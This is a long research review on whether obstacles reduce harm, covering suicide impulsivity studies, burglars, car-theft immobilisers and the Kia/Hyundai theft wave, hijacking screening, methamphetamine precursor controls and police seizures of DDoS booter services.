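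Seiden's study, which supporters of bridge barriers often cite, can't show what a barrier alone would do. Someone had intervened with each of the 515 people in it, and many presumably then saw a doctor or had relatives who kept watch, none of which a fence provides. The study also includes only people who hesitated long enough for somebody to reach them, so it misses those who jumped at once. For both reasons, the survivors' prospects were probably better than those of people stopped only by a fence. Counts of deaths at other sites after a barrier goes up are better evidence of what a barrier does.

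### Quick decisions with a long history

Some researchers think the familiar figures are badly misleading. In *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, Anestis and colleagues (2014) argue that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive" because it is too frightening and painful to attempt without forethought. They also pooled studies of impulsive personality, which, according to Psychiatric Times, barely predicted later suicidal behaviour (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations).

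That number is a poor measure of how long people deliberate, because a cautious person can still make a sudden decision. Deisenhammer and colleagues found no link between how impulsive their patients generally were and how long the crisis had lasted. The argument about forethought is stronger. Of the 176 people in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* who had thought about suicide but said they had never made a plan, 65% had thought of a method, and 29% of those who answered a further question had taken preparatory steps. In *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, 44% of survey participants who had attempted suicide called the attempt impulsive or opportunistic, but three of the seven people interviewed in depth had lived with suicidal thoughts for years.

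One proposed explanation is "mental shelving", in which someone makes a plan in one crisis, puts it aside, and retrieves it in a later crisis so quickly that the attempt looks unplanned. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, tested this by following 2,744 patients of American military clinics for a year. Of the 52 who reported suicidal behaviour, 30 (58%) said that their suicidal thoughts or plans had begun on the same day as the behaviour or later. If shelved plans explained the speed, these 30 should have been more likely than the rest to have been suicidal before. But 70% of them had such a history, compared with 77% of the people whose crisis had built up more slowly.

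The test is small. Over a third of the patients had no follow-up data, and the interviews were six months apart, so people still had to remember the day a thought began. The 70% figure also partly supports Anestis and colleagues, because most of these sudden attempts came from people who had thought about suicide at some point.

Delay could still work for someone who has thought about suicide for years, as long as the wish rises and falls. Such a person may be in danger for only a few hours at a time. But planning affects which obstacles can work. A person who expects another crisis can buy what they need in a calm week, and a delay at the shop then won't help when the crisis comes. Buying ahead does not get around an obstacle at the place where the person would act.

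### Memory, and the people who died

Interviewers have to rely on what survivors remember or are willing to say. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that people may play down or exaggerate an attempt they survived. Some may find it easier to tell a doctor that the attempt was sudden than to admit they had planned it for months. They may also not remember clearly when they decided. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people described a sudden decision, but they had not resolved their doubts beforehand. For someone who has been torn for weeks, the "decision" may just be the last time their feelings shifted.

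Researchers cannot interview people who died by suicide. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* treats it as well established that these people had premeditated for weeks, months or even years, whereas *Eight 'truths' about suicide* describes some deaths as impulsive and others as long planned. Simon and colleagues suspect that their 24% figure is too low for fatal attempts, because studies of people who died often classify most of the deaths as impulsive.

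The Japanese data show how hard it is to settle this. Of the people whose first suicidal thoughts came on the day of the attempt, 1.2% died, compared with 3.3% of those who had been thinking about it for more than a week. But Otsuka and colleagues could not establish the timing for another 544 people, of whom 52 (9.6%) died, out of 88 deaths in total.

Of the 36 deaths with known timing, 16 (44%) followed suicidal thoughts that began the same day. Among all 88 deaths, the share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 52 were of this kind, to 77%, if all of them were. That range is too wide to show what is typical, but even the lowest figure means that some people die within a day of first thinking about suicide in that crisis.

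### What burglars and young hackers say

Burglars, by contrast, may remember more planning than they did. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright, in *Burglars on Burglary* (1984), interviewed more than 300 convicted burglars in England. Most said they had decided to commit a burglary before looking for a suitable target, and few described simply seizing a chance. Paul Cromwell and two colleagues, in *Breaking and Entering* (1991), went back with 30 active burglars in Texas to places they had broken into. Many crimes the burglars had described as planned turned out to have been largely opportunistic. Cromwell and his colleagues called this "rational reconstruction", meaning that people remember what a competent burglar would have done.

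Suicide survivors may have reasons to understate how much they planned, and burglars may have reasons to overstate it, so both kinds of interview need to be checked against evidence other than the person's own account.

In a 2012 survey of 422 imprisoned burglars by researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, 41% said their burglaries were usually spur-of-the-moment and only 12% said they usually planned them. About half gave drugs as their main reason. A need for drug money may lead to a quick decision, but the need recurs, so a delay should only postpone the crime. About 60% said they would look for another target if they found an alarm, which fits the idea that burglars respond to obstacles but also suggests that alarms displace many burglaries to other targets. A foundation linked to the alarm industry paid for the survey.

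Young cyber offenders describe a more gradual path into offending. *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), a report by Britain's National Crime Agency, draws on interviews with offenders and people on the fringes of offending. Many had started on forums about cheating in video games or modifying them, then moved on to minor hacking. They cared more about the challenge and their reputation among friends than about money. Free, ready-made tools let them start with little skill. The group was small and included only people who had come to the attention of the police.

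A cooling-off period would make little sense for such people, because there is no single moment of decision to delay. Their accounts also complicate the threshold model, which treats effort only as a deterrent. Someone who hacks to impress friends may value the difficulty, and a tool that removes it might make the attack less impressive. But a beginner who would not have got past the early stages without the tool may continue long enough to learn harder techniques.

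### Impulses and projects

Fraud, breaking into a company's network and building a weapon can take weeks or months. The motive does not have to fade for such a project to fail, because people get stuck, bored or busy with something else. Suppose that after each hour of work there is a 5% chance that the person gives up for good. The share who finish a task of *c* hours is then

0.95^*c*.

On these invented numbers, 13% of people who start a 40-hour task finish it, compared with 36% for a 20-hour task and 81% for a 4-hour task. Halving the work from 40 hours to 20 therefore nearly triples the number who finish, even if the same number start. Adding a compulsory wait that involves no work would not change these percentages.

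If the dropout model is right, people abandon many attempts for each one they complete. Police records would miss most of the abandoned attempts, since a half-finished fraud rarely has a victim to report it. A tool could also increase the number of completed crimes by helping people at the points where they usually give up, even if it saved them little time overall.

An assault after a quarrel, an angry threat or a humiliating picture of a former partner is probably closer to a passing impulse. An obstacle that lasts an evening may be enough to prevent such an act, while a tool that carries it out in a minute leaves no time for second thoughts. But the same act can also be part of a project. Someone who wants to make such a picture in a rage may have calmed down by morning, whereas a man who has harassed the same woman for months will still want to make it.

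## Planned crime: car theft, hijacking and drug ingredients

An obstacle to planned crime has to make the crime fail or make it too much trouble, because it can't simply outlast the motive. Making car theft harder reduces it substantially, but the drug trade has recovered from most obstacles within a few years.

### Kias, Hyundais and a viral video

An *engine immobiliser* is an electronic device that stops a car from starting unless the right key is present. In the 2015 model year, it was standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models in the United States, compared with 96% of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025), an analysis of American insurance claims. Anyone who knew a simple trick could start many of the Hyundai and Kia cars without a key.

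For years hardly anyone seems to have known about the weakness. Before 2020, owners of the two brands made theft claims about as often as other drivers. In 2021 a loose group of teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing the cars and joyriding in them, and thefts of the vulnerable models in the city rose by over 2,500%. In June 2022 the videos suddenly became popular across the country. Learning how to start the cars now took a few minutes, though starting them was no easier than before.

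Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, treated the videos' sudden popularity as a natural experiment. Journalists had obtained monthly theft counts from the police in 63 large cities. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, where thefts had already risen, apparently because word had spread locally. In the other 60 cities he ran a difference-in-differences analysis from January 2021 to August 2023, using all other cars as the comparison. In simplified form, his model is

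ln(expected thefts) = city-and-model effect + month effect + *βKP* + other factors,

where *K* is 1 for the vulnerable Kias and Hyundais and 0 for other cars, and *P* is 1 from June 2022 onwards and 0 before. The estimate of *β* is 2.02, which means that thefts of the vulnerable models became about 7.5 times as frequent relative to other cars, a rise of 656%. The average city went from about 10 such thefts a month to about 75. Over 15 months the 60 cities had roughly 64,000 extra thefts.

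The timing is consistent with the idea that the videos caused the rise in thefts. Thefts of the two groups of cars moved in parallel until June 2022. Google searches for the videos' main hashtag jumped at the start of that month, and thefts of the vulnerable cars rose at once, then levelled off after about eight months. Searches for "Kia theft" rose about a month after the hashtag searches, so interest in the videos came before public alarm about the thefts.

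As with the English steering locks, the 656% would exaggerate the effect if thieves had switched from one group of cars to the other. Rollins's raw figures suggest that few did. He grouped the cities by how many Facebook friendships linked them to Milwaukee, as a measure of how likely their residents were to see the videos.

| Monthly thefts per 10,000 people | Before June 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
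| Strong ties to Milwaukee: vulnerable Kias and Hyundais | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Strong ties: other cars | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Weak ties: vulnerable Kias and Hyundais | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Weak ties: other cars | 4.43 | 4.15 |

Thefts of other cars hardly fell in the strongly tied cities, so most of the thefts there were additional. After adjustment, thefts of other cars rose by about 20% relative to the weakly tied cities. Rollins suggests that the police may have been overstretched, or that some of the new thieves also took other cars.

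The Facebook comparison also makes other explanations less likely. The rise in thefts of the vulnerable models was about 55% larger in cities with strong Facebook ties to Milwaukee, and there is no obvious reason why a national crime wave or a fall in police numbers would produce that pattern. Strongly tied cities did differ in other ways, for instance by tending to be nearer Milwaukee and to have slightly more crime to begin with. When Rollins allowed for income, unemployment, population and several other factors one at a time, the result became less precise but stayed large.

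In separate records from 825 police agencies, car thefts had risen 22% more in strongly tied cities than in weakly tied ones by the end of 2022, and arrests for car theft had risen 16% more. Violent crime, drug crime and burglary did not change significantly. Vandalism rose by 6%, probably because some attempted car thefts failed. Burglars therefore do not seem to have switched to stealing cars, and the new thieves did not quickly move on to other offences.

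### Ease or attention?

The videos made theft easier and also gave people a new reason to steal. A teenager who took a Kia could film it and win attention from his friends. Rollins thinks this attention was the main motive, and points to the ages of those arrested. In strongly tied cities, car theft arrests rose by an extra 27% among minors, 33% among people aged 18 to 25 and 13% among those aged 26 to 30, with no clear change among people in their early thirties. Before the videos, the median age at arrest for car theft had been 31.

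That pattern would also appear if young people simply saw more of the videos, and Rollins accepts that he can't separate the two explanations. In the threshold model's terms, the effort fell, the reward rose, and many more people had the crime in mind, all in the same month, so the 656% is the combined effect of all three.

Thefts of the vulnerable cars rose in Denver and Los Angeles, which Rollins left out, before the videos were popular. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that knowing the trick was probably enough to tempt some thieves without a national audience. A better test would be to make the cars hard to steal again while the videos were still famous. The manufacturers came close to doing this in February 2023.

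### What the software fix did

Hyundai and Kia offered owners a free software upgrade that stops the car from starting unless the key is in the ignition, along with a window sticker to warn thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for upgraded cars with claims for eligible cars not yet upgraded, controlling for factors including model, state, traffic density and driver age. The first results appeared in *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), an announcement by the institute's sister organisation, IIHS. A second set of results covered a further year.

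| Upgraded cars compared with others | Claims to December 2023 | Claims to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | −53% | −46% |
| Thefts of the whole car | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism claims | +61% | +50% |

How easy the cars were to steal clearly mattered. Thefts of whole cars fell by at least half with the upgrade, even though thieves could still have filmed themselves. Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, so the two groups may have differed in ways the institute could not measure, but such differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

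The vandalism figures suggest that the upgrade did not at first reduce attempts. In the second half of 2023, Hyundais and Kias overall had 11.7 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims for every 1,000 cars insured for a year. If cars without the upgrade had those rates, upgraded cars would have had about 5.5 theft claims and 14.5 vandalism claims, lowering the total only from 20.7 to 20.0. Thieves seem to have broken into upgraded cars about as often as before and then failed to start them. The window sticker apparently deterred thieves less than the blinking light on Clarke's coded car radios did.

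Theft attempts do seem to have fallen later. Between mid-2023 and December 2024, theft claims fell by 71% for eligible Hyundais and 68% for eligible Kias, and vandalism claims also fell during 2024. The upgrade's direct protection can explain only a small part of the drop in thefts. By the end of 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's records had the software. If it prevented 46% of thefts of those cars and changed nothing else, thefts of eligible Hyundais would have fallen by about 19%. Even if 60% of the cars had the software, as the manufacturers reported for July 2024, thefts would have fallen by only about 28%.

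Thefts of cars without the upgrade were falling too, which is why the estimated benefit shrank from 53% to 46%. The institute suggests that thieves had heard about the fix and stopped trying. The fad may also have faded, as the institute's senior vice president had predicted. In 2025, when car theft was falling across the country, the National Insurance Crime Bureau credited the upgrades, police work and a weaker market for stolen parts, according to Columbia Gorge News. Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributed.

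The decline is evidence against the strongest version of Mowshowitz's argument about norms, according to which attempts should have stayed high once people were used to stealing these cars. But thefts did not return to normal. In December 2024 the eligible cars still had 10 to 11 theft claims per 1,000, compared with fewer than three for all makes together. Some of that gap may be due to drivers who skipped the upgrade or forgot to lock the car in the way the software requires.

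### Europe's immobiliser rule

Other countries had already dealt with the same weakness by law. From October 1998, every new car sold in the European Union had to have an immobiliser. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses this rule to estimate the device's effect in the Netherlands, where the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% to 100% in four years. Whether a car had an immobiliser now depended mainly on when it was built, and much less on how worried its owner was about theft.

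They compared theft rates for 24 popular models between 1995 and 2008, allowing for the calendar year, the car's age, the model and the year of manufacture. Different models got the device in different years, so they could separate its effect from general improvements in newer cars. They also found that thefts of a model's older, unprotected versions rose once protected ones were on the road, although the estimate was imprecise.

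In the working paper, van Ours and Vollaard estimated a net reduction in theft of 46% to 50%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports 40%. In the working paper they interpreted the coefficients directly as percentages, which may partly explain the difference. The model predicts the logarithm of the theft rate, so a coefficient of −0.46 means a fall of 37%.

The same coefficients show how much a result like this depends on how many cars have the device. Protected cars had a coefficient of −0.46, and older cars exposed to displacement had one of +0.26, a rise of about 30%. Suppose all the cars would otherwise have had the same risk of theft. The change in total thefts would then be roughly as follows:

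| Share of cars with an immobiliser | Change in total thefts |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4% |
| 90% | −30% |
| 100% | −37% |

At the halfway point, displacement would have cancelled nearly all of the benefit, much as it did in London after the steering-lock rule. The full effect would have appeared only once owners had scrapped most of the older cars and thieves had few easy targets left, so a researcher who evaluated the rule after five years might have called it a failure.

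The effect varied with the price of the car. Immobilisers roughly halved thefts of the two cheapest classes but reduced thefts of executive cars by only about 15%, a drop that could be due to chance. Van Ours and Vollaard cite police investigators who thought joyriders and people who wanted a lift home were easier to deter than professionals who stole cars to sell. If they were right, most joyriders would be marginal actors, with committed actors more common among the professionals.

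Models built up to ten years after the change were as well protected as those built just after it. Thieves eventually found a way to defeat the device, but it took preparation and technical knowledge that a joyrider was unlikely to have. They also don't seem to have switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft in the Netherlands was falling throughout. According to the published paper, 34 cars need the device to prevent one theft. At 50 euros a car, each prevented theft costs 1,700 euros, well below most estimates of what a car theft costs society.

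A Dutch building rule had a similar effect on burglary. From 1999, new homes needed burglary-proof doors and windows. The same two economists estimated in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* that the rule reduced burglaries of new homes by 26%, from 1.1% of homes a year to 0.8%.

### Did immobilisers end the American car theft boom?

Car theft in the United States fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, attributes the fall to immobilisers, although no American law required them on every new car. From the late 1980s, federal law encouraged manufacturers to protect the models thieves liked most. In industry data, thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group without them, and thefts of new, protected vehicles declined before thefts of older ones.

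Farrell also thinks the Dutch estimate of 40% is too low. It leaves out luxury and sports cars, which had high theft rates and got immobilisers early. It also measures displacement in years when many cars were still unprotected. He concludes that immobilisers probably explain all of the Dutch decline.

Both criticisms are fair, but his conclusion goes well beyond them. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser in 2010. If all cars had been equally at risk and the device had prevented 80% of thefts from the protected ones, total thefts would have fallen by about 27% by that year. Protecting the most popular targets first would have increased that figure, perhaps by a lot. But burglary and robbery also fell in those decades, and whatever reduced them may have reduced car theft too. Farrell suggests that the decline in car theft may have caused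 some of the wider decline, because young offenders often begin with cars. Comparing protected and unprotected cars can't test that much larger claim.

Other researchers have attributed about half of the declines in car theft in England and Wales and in Australia to immobilisers. Farrell disputes both estimates, partly because some cars had immobilisers years before the law required them and Australia also fitted them to older cars. A 2015 review he cites found that 15 of 16 studies reported a reduction in theft. Almost everyone agrees that immobilisers reduced theft, but researchers disagree about how much of the long decline they explain.

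The Kia thefts are some of the best evidence for Farrell's view. After car theft had fallen for 30 years, people learned that one group of cars still lacked engine immobilizers, and thefts of those cars rose severalfold within months. Many young Americans were evidently still willing to steal a car if it was easy enough.

### Hijackers and airport screening

From January 1973 American airports had to screen every passenger and search all hand luggage. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to almost none the following year. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), the economist William Landes estimated that without screening and the increased chance of capture, there would have been between 41 and 67 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 in addition to the 11 that occurred.

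Screening made hijackings harder and also more likely to end in arrest, so it doesn't test the effect of effort alone. In February 1973, Cuba, where many earlier hijackers had wanted to go, also agreed to punish hijackers or send them back. That agreement could have reduced hijackings even without screening, and the two measures came too close together to separate their effects using annual totals.

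Landes studied only hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used quarterly counts of several types of attack between 1968 and 1988 to test whether international terrorists switched to other types when a new policy began. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Similarly, when American embassies strengthened their defences, attacks on the buildings fell but assassinations of officials elsewhere increased.

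Counts of attacks can't show that the same groups switched methods, and political violence was increasing in many countries for other reasons. Still, the pattern fits people who want publicity or concessions and don't much care how they get them. A lone hijacker who wanted to fly to Cuba had few alternatives, but an organised group seeking its prisoners' release could take hostages almost anywhere.

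### Cutting off the ingredients for methamphetamine

Methamphetamine is an addictive stimulant. Its makers have mostly relied on a few ingredients that only large factories can produce, so governments have tried to stop the drug by controlling those ingredients, which drug companies also use in cold medicines.

In mid-1995, the American government disrupted the wholesale supply of methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially at any point.

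Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market", in a conclusion that the security writer Adam Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. The producers depended on a few suppliers, so the government could hurt nearly all of them at once. Dobkin and Nicosia doubt that it could do the same to producers of cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

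The next round of controls targeted individual purchases. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of the cold medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of reach. Most also required buyers to show identification. These are small obstacles, much like Britain's limits on paracetamol. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that acted at different times and found that the rules reduced the number of drug laboratories by 36%.

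The police find only some laboratories, so this figure assumes that the share they found stayed the same. Some officers used the new sales records to identify suspects, which would have raised that share, so the true fall was probably larger. The number of laboratories fell by 32% and 54% in the two smaller size groups, while the 22% fall among the largest was not statistically significant. Amateurs who bought their ingredients in shops seem to have given up more often than large producers, which is consistent with the threshold model.

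But the drug was still as easy to get as before. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in its price, no fall in its purity and no change in how often employees or hospital patients tested positive. Such tests detect any use over several days, so they could miss a modest fall in how much each person took. But a shortage would normally have raised the price. The laboratories that closed had supplied only part of the market, and producers in Mexico were ready to supply the rest. Closing them was still worthwhile, because home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste.

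Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied laws that required a prescription for medicines used to make illegal drugs. They concluded that these laws could reduce the number of small laboratories but would probably not affect drug use much, because production could move out of state.

### How long ingredient controls last

Some research suggests that the effects can last longer. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies of ingredient controls by James K. Cunningham (a different Cunningham) and his colleagues. In these studies, controls on wholesalers often reduced drug purity, hospital admissions and arrests, with some effects lasting one to three years. A few controls in Mexico and one American rule on a cocaine ingredient seemed to have effects for up to eight years. After the American rule, cocaine's price doubled and the share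 of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. The four federal limits on retail sales had little or no effect on methamphetamine use.

The largest recent effect on methamphetamine came from closing one company, which was accused of illegally importing ingredients. After the Mexican authorities shut it in 2007, treatment admissions fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. Mexico banned the ingredients completely the following year, but the ban had much less effect, perhaps because the closure had already removed the main source.

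Giommoni admires this research but lists several problems with it. Similar rules had very different effects, and the researchers did not always rule out other explanations for a sudden change in the market. The Canadian results are a particular problem. Methamphetamine in the United States became purer after two Canadian controls in 2003, and hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20% after the second. One proposed explanation is that large criminal organisations replaced small producers who could no longer get supplies. Clarke had warned in general terms that this could happen. If this explanation is right, a control can leave the surviving producers stronger than before.

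The longer history of methamphetamine is also discouraging. Federal laws in 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000 each left some products unregulated, and producers switched to those products each time, according to Dobkin and colleagues. Drug Enforcement Administration figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that the price of a pure gram in the United States fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Part of that change was a recovery from the disruption of 2007, but supply had clearly not stayed scarce, and by 2015 Mexico was the main source.

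The meth trade has since grown too large for a limit on cold medicine to affect. The Washington Examiner's *'Operation Hydra' nets largest meth seizure in US history* reports that American agents seized more than 300,000 kilograms of meth ingredients that two ships were carrying from Shanghai to Mexico for the Sinaloa Cartel's laboratories.

### Why some effects last and others fade

| Change | Size of the effect | How long it lasted |
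|---|---|---|
| Immobilisers in the Netherlands | 40% fewer car thefts | No weakening in ten years |
| Kia and Hyundai software | 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars | Nearly two years so far, as thefts of other Kias and Hyundais also fell |
| Airport screening in the United States | 41 to 67 fewer hijackings, together with a higher chance of capture | At least four years, but some terrorists probably switched methods |
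| Disruption of ingredient supplies, 1995 | Price tripled; hospital admissions halved | Four months for price, about 18 months for admissions |
| State limits on cold medicine, 2004–2006 | 36% fewer laboratories | No measurable effect on drug use at any point |

One difference is who has to overcome the obstacle. A joyrider must get past the immobiliser himself, while a methamphetamine user only has to find a dealer. Suppose a new rule adds 1,000 hours to a producer's work each year. If he sells 100,000 doses, that comes to 36 seconds a dose, and his customers will hardly notice. Someone who made the drug only for himself would have to do all 1,000 hours, and would almost certainly stop. An obstacle that would stop nearly every individual may therefore have very little effect when an organised supplier can overcome it for them.

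Profit matters because it pays for finding ways around a barrier. A drug producer with addicted customers has a steady income to spend on new ingredients and new routes, and if he fails, his market will attract someone else. Car theft shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since immobilisers did least to protect the expensive cars that professionals steal to sell. Joyriders had little money to gain and nobody to do the technical work for them.

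Substitutes can also become scarcer or more plentiful over time. Dutch thieves could steal older cars instead, but fewer of these remained each year, so the immobiliser rule probably worked better after ten years than after three. American drug users could turn to Mexican imports, which became more plentiful. Early results would therefore have understated the long-term effect of the immobiliser rule and overstated that of the 1995 disruption.

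A market that relies on a few large suppliers is easier to disrupt, as the government found in 1995, but the suppliers who replace them may be better organised. The Milwaukee teenagers were also suppliers in a sense, because a few of them learned how to steal the cars and thousands of other people could then skip that effort for free. Closing a supplier of drugs, or of paid attacks on websites, at least interrupts sales, but nobody could take back what people had learned from the videos, so the manufacturers had to change the cars.

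## Attack services and published tools in cybercrime

A *booter* is a website that customers pay to flood an internet address with traffic until it stops responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Customers open an account and name a target, and they need no technical skill. Police have closed many booters on known dates, and each closure made attacks harder to buy for a while. Researchers can therefore treat the closures as natural experiments on how effort affects misuse.

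### From skill to subscription

Schneier's script kiddies still had to find an attack program and get it running. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals later sold toolkits and then rented out finished attacks, and that each stage greatly reduced the skill and money required. Subscriptions to booters, which rent out such attacks, start at a few dollars, and about $20 a month buys unlimited use. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) found from leaked records that vDOS, a large booter, earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. That is about 65 cents of revenue per attack.

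Booters sell attacks that work, though they can be weaker than advertised. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks from popular booters and aimed them at their own equipment. The ordinary packages cost between $8 and $20 and sent about 1.4 gigabits a second on average, more than most home connections can handle. A premium package costing $179 was advertised at 80 gigabits a second or more but peaked at about 20.

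Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. They take few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to seized booter sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the research by Vu and colleagues, concludes that typical customers are inexperienced. But many booter operators began as customers, so a service that lets beginners attack without training can also produce future suppliers.

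Running a booter can take little skill, because small booters can resell attacks that larger ones carry out. After the seizures of 2022, Vu and colleagues logged the automated requests that other people's software was still sending to the seized sites, and 97% went to ten booters. The supply of methamphetamine ingredients was similarly concentrated in 1995, when the American government disrupted it for a few months.

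### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost an address in December.

Of the 48 booters that police took down in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most had registered a nearly identical address. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine that police took down twice were quicker the second time at getting a new address online after registering it, taking a median of one hour.

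Customers did not return as readily. Vu and colleagues estimate that the revived sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the originals, though their rounded daily figures (about 5,000 visits, down from between 20,000 and 25,000) suggest a fall closer to 75% to 80%.

To test whether attacks also fell, the researchers used four sets of records. Two came from decoy servers that imitate the badly configured machines booters use to amplify their traffic. The third came from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the fourth from the running totals that booters publish to impress buyers. The researchers fitted an interrupted time series model to each set, allowing for the time of year and the existing trend. They report that attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, for at most about six weeks, and that the second wave had little effect.

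The table shows the coefficients of their models converted into percentages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last column covers the same season a year before the first wave, when there were no seizures.

| Source of the attack counts | First wave | Second wave | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
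| NETSCOUT, attack types most linked to booters | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, other attack types | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

The final column makes the effect of the seizures harder to judge, because in three of the five rows attacks fell about as much or more over an ordinary Christmas. The estimates are also imprecise. The 39% in the first row could plausibly be anything from 3% to 62%.

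Vu and colleagues recognise the problem and call the measured drop an upper bound. In their favour, the 2022 decline was significant in all four datasets, compared with only two for the 2021 decline. NETSCOUT's count of booter-style attacks also reached its lowest level around the time of the first wave. The seizures probably reduced attacks, but perhaps by less than the headline figure.

### Why attacks recovered when visitors didn't

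Attacks did not stay low even though four-fifths of the traffic disappeared, partly because customers had other places to go. Two booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small ones appeared. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, so many users evidently knew of more than one.

Visitors also differ in how much they attack. Someone who looks at a booter once counts as a visitor, and so does a subscriber who launches attacks every evening. One user's software kept sending requests to a seized site for months, apparently without anyone noticing that the site had closed. Vu and colleagues think this user was probably a reseller. If most of the visitors who disappeared had rarely attacked anyone, their absence would barely reduce the total number of attacks.

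The second wave fits this explanation. It cut visits to the revived sites by 70%, but visits recovered within two weeks. The researchers infer that the remaining users were fewer and more committed. The threshold model also predicts this, since an obstacle should first deter people who were barely willing to make the effort. Records of what individual customers did would be stronger evidence.

The campaign gave people reason to fear arrest as well as changing the effort involved. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered, and police visited a few of them in person. Many users had believed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them, but that belief has become much less common on HackForums, a large hacking forum. Fear of arrest may therefore explain some of the drop in both visitors and booters. The day after the first wave, an operator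 in one chat channel called the business "risky and unsustainable".

### Two readings of the 2018 seizures

The FBI had tried something similar on 19 December 2018, when it seized 15 booter addresses and announced three arrests. Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about what happened next.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used data from decoy servers to estimate that attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later estimated that attacks recovered in about six weeks. Kopp and colleagues examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They found that traffic to the machines that amplify attacks dropped by at least 60% for two common attack types, but they found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of victims.

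The studies counted different things. Kopp and colleagues counted only victims hit by more than one gigabit of traffic a second from more than ten machines, which leaves out many small attacks on home users. They also compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizure with the same number of days after it, without adjusting for the season.

It is unclear whether attacks normally rise or fall around Christmas. Collier and colleagues write that they usually increase over the holidays, in which case a flat count would hide a benefit from police action. Vu and colleagues note that declines are also common, so a fall in attacks could make the benefit look larger than it was. Police like to act just before Christmas to try to prevent a holiday surge, but this timing makes their results much harder to measure.

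Two details suggest that the 2018 seizures worked for a while. Attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while those on French targets barely changed (−1%), perhaps because France has a large French-language booter market that the seizures did not disrupt. And by the booters' own figures, attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the seized booters came back under a similar name, whereas a Christmas lull should have ended in January.

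The same study credits the closure of HackForums' booter marketplace in October 2016 with a 30% fall lasting 13 weeks, longer than the effect of any seizure it measured. Booters were still running, but buyers had lost the main place to find them. This looks like a large effect from a modest obstacle, although part of the fall may be due to an international operation against booter users during the same 13 weeks, in which police made 34 arrests.

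The way Collier and colleagues built their model also has a weakness. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, found five, and matched each to a police action or court case. Their timeline has a dozen such events in under three years, so a random dip would often have fallen near one. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely for the larger effects, but the shorter ones, such as a three-week fall after a sentencing, deserve little weight.

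### When paying became harder

Payment problems isolate the effect of effort better than seizures do. Researchers worked with PayPal to close the accounts that booters used to collect money. After that, a booter's account lasted an average of about 3.5 days, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security (2015). Some booters went out of business, and more than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin, which sharply reduced their number of active customers. Those booters still sold attacks, but buyers had to get Bitcoin first.

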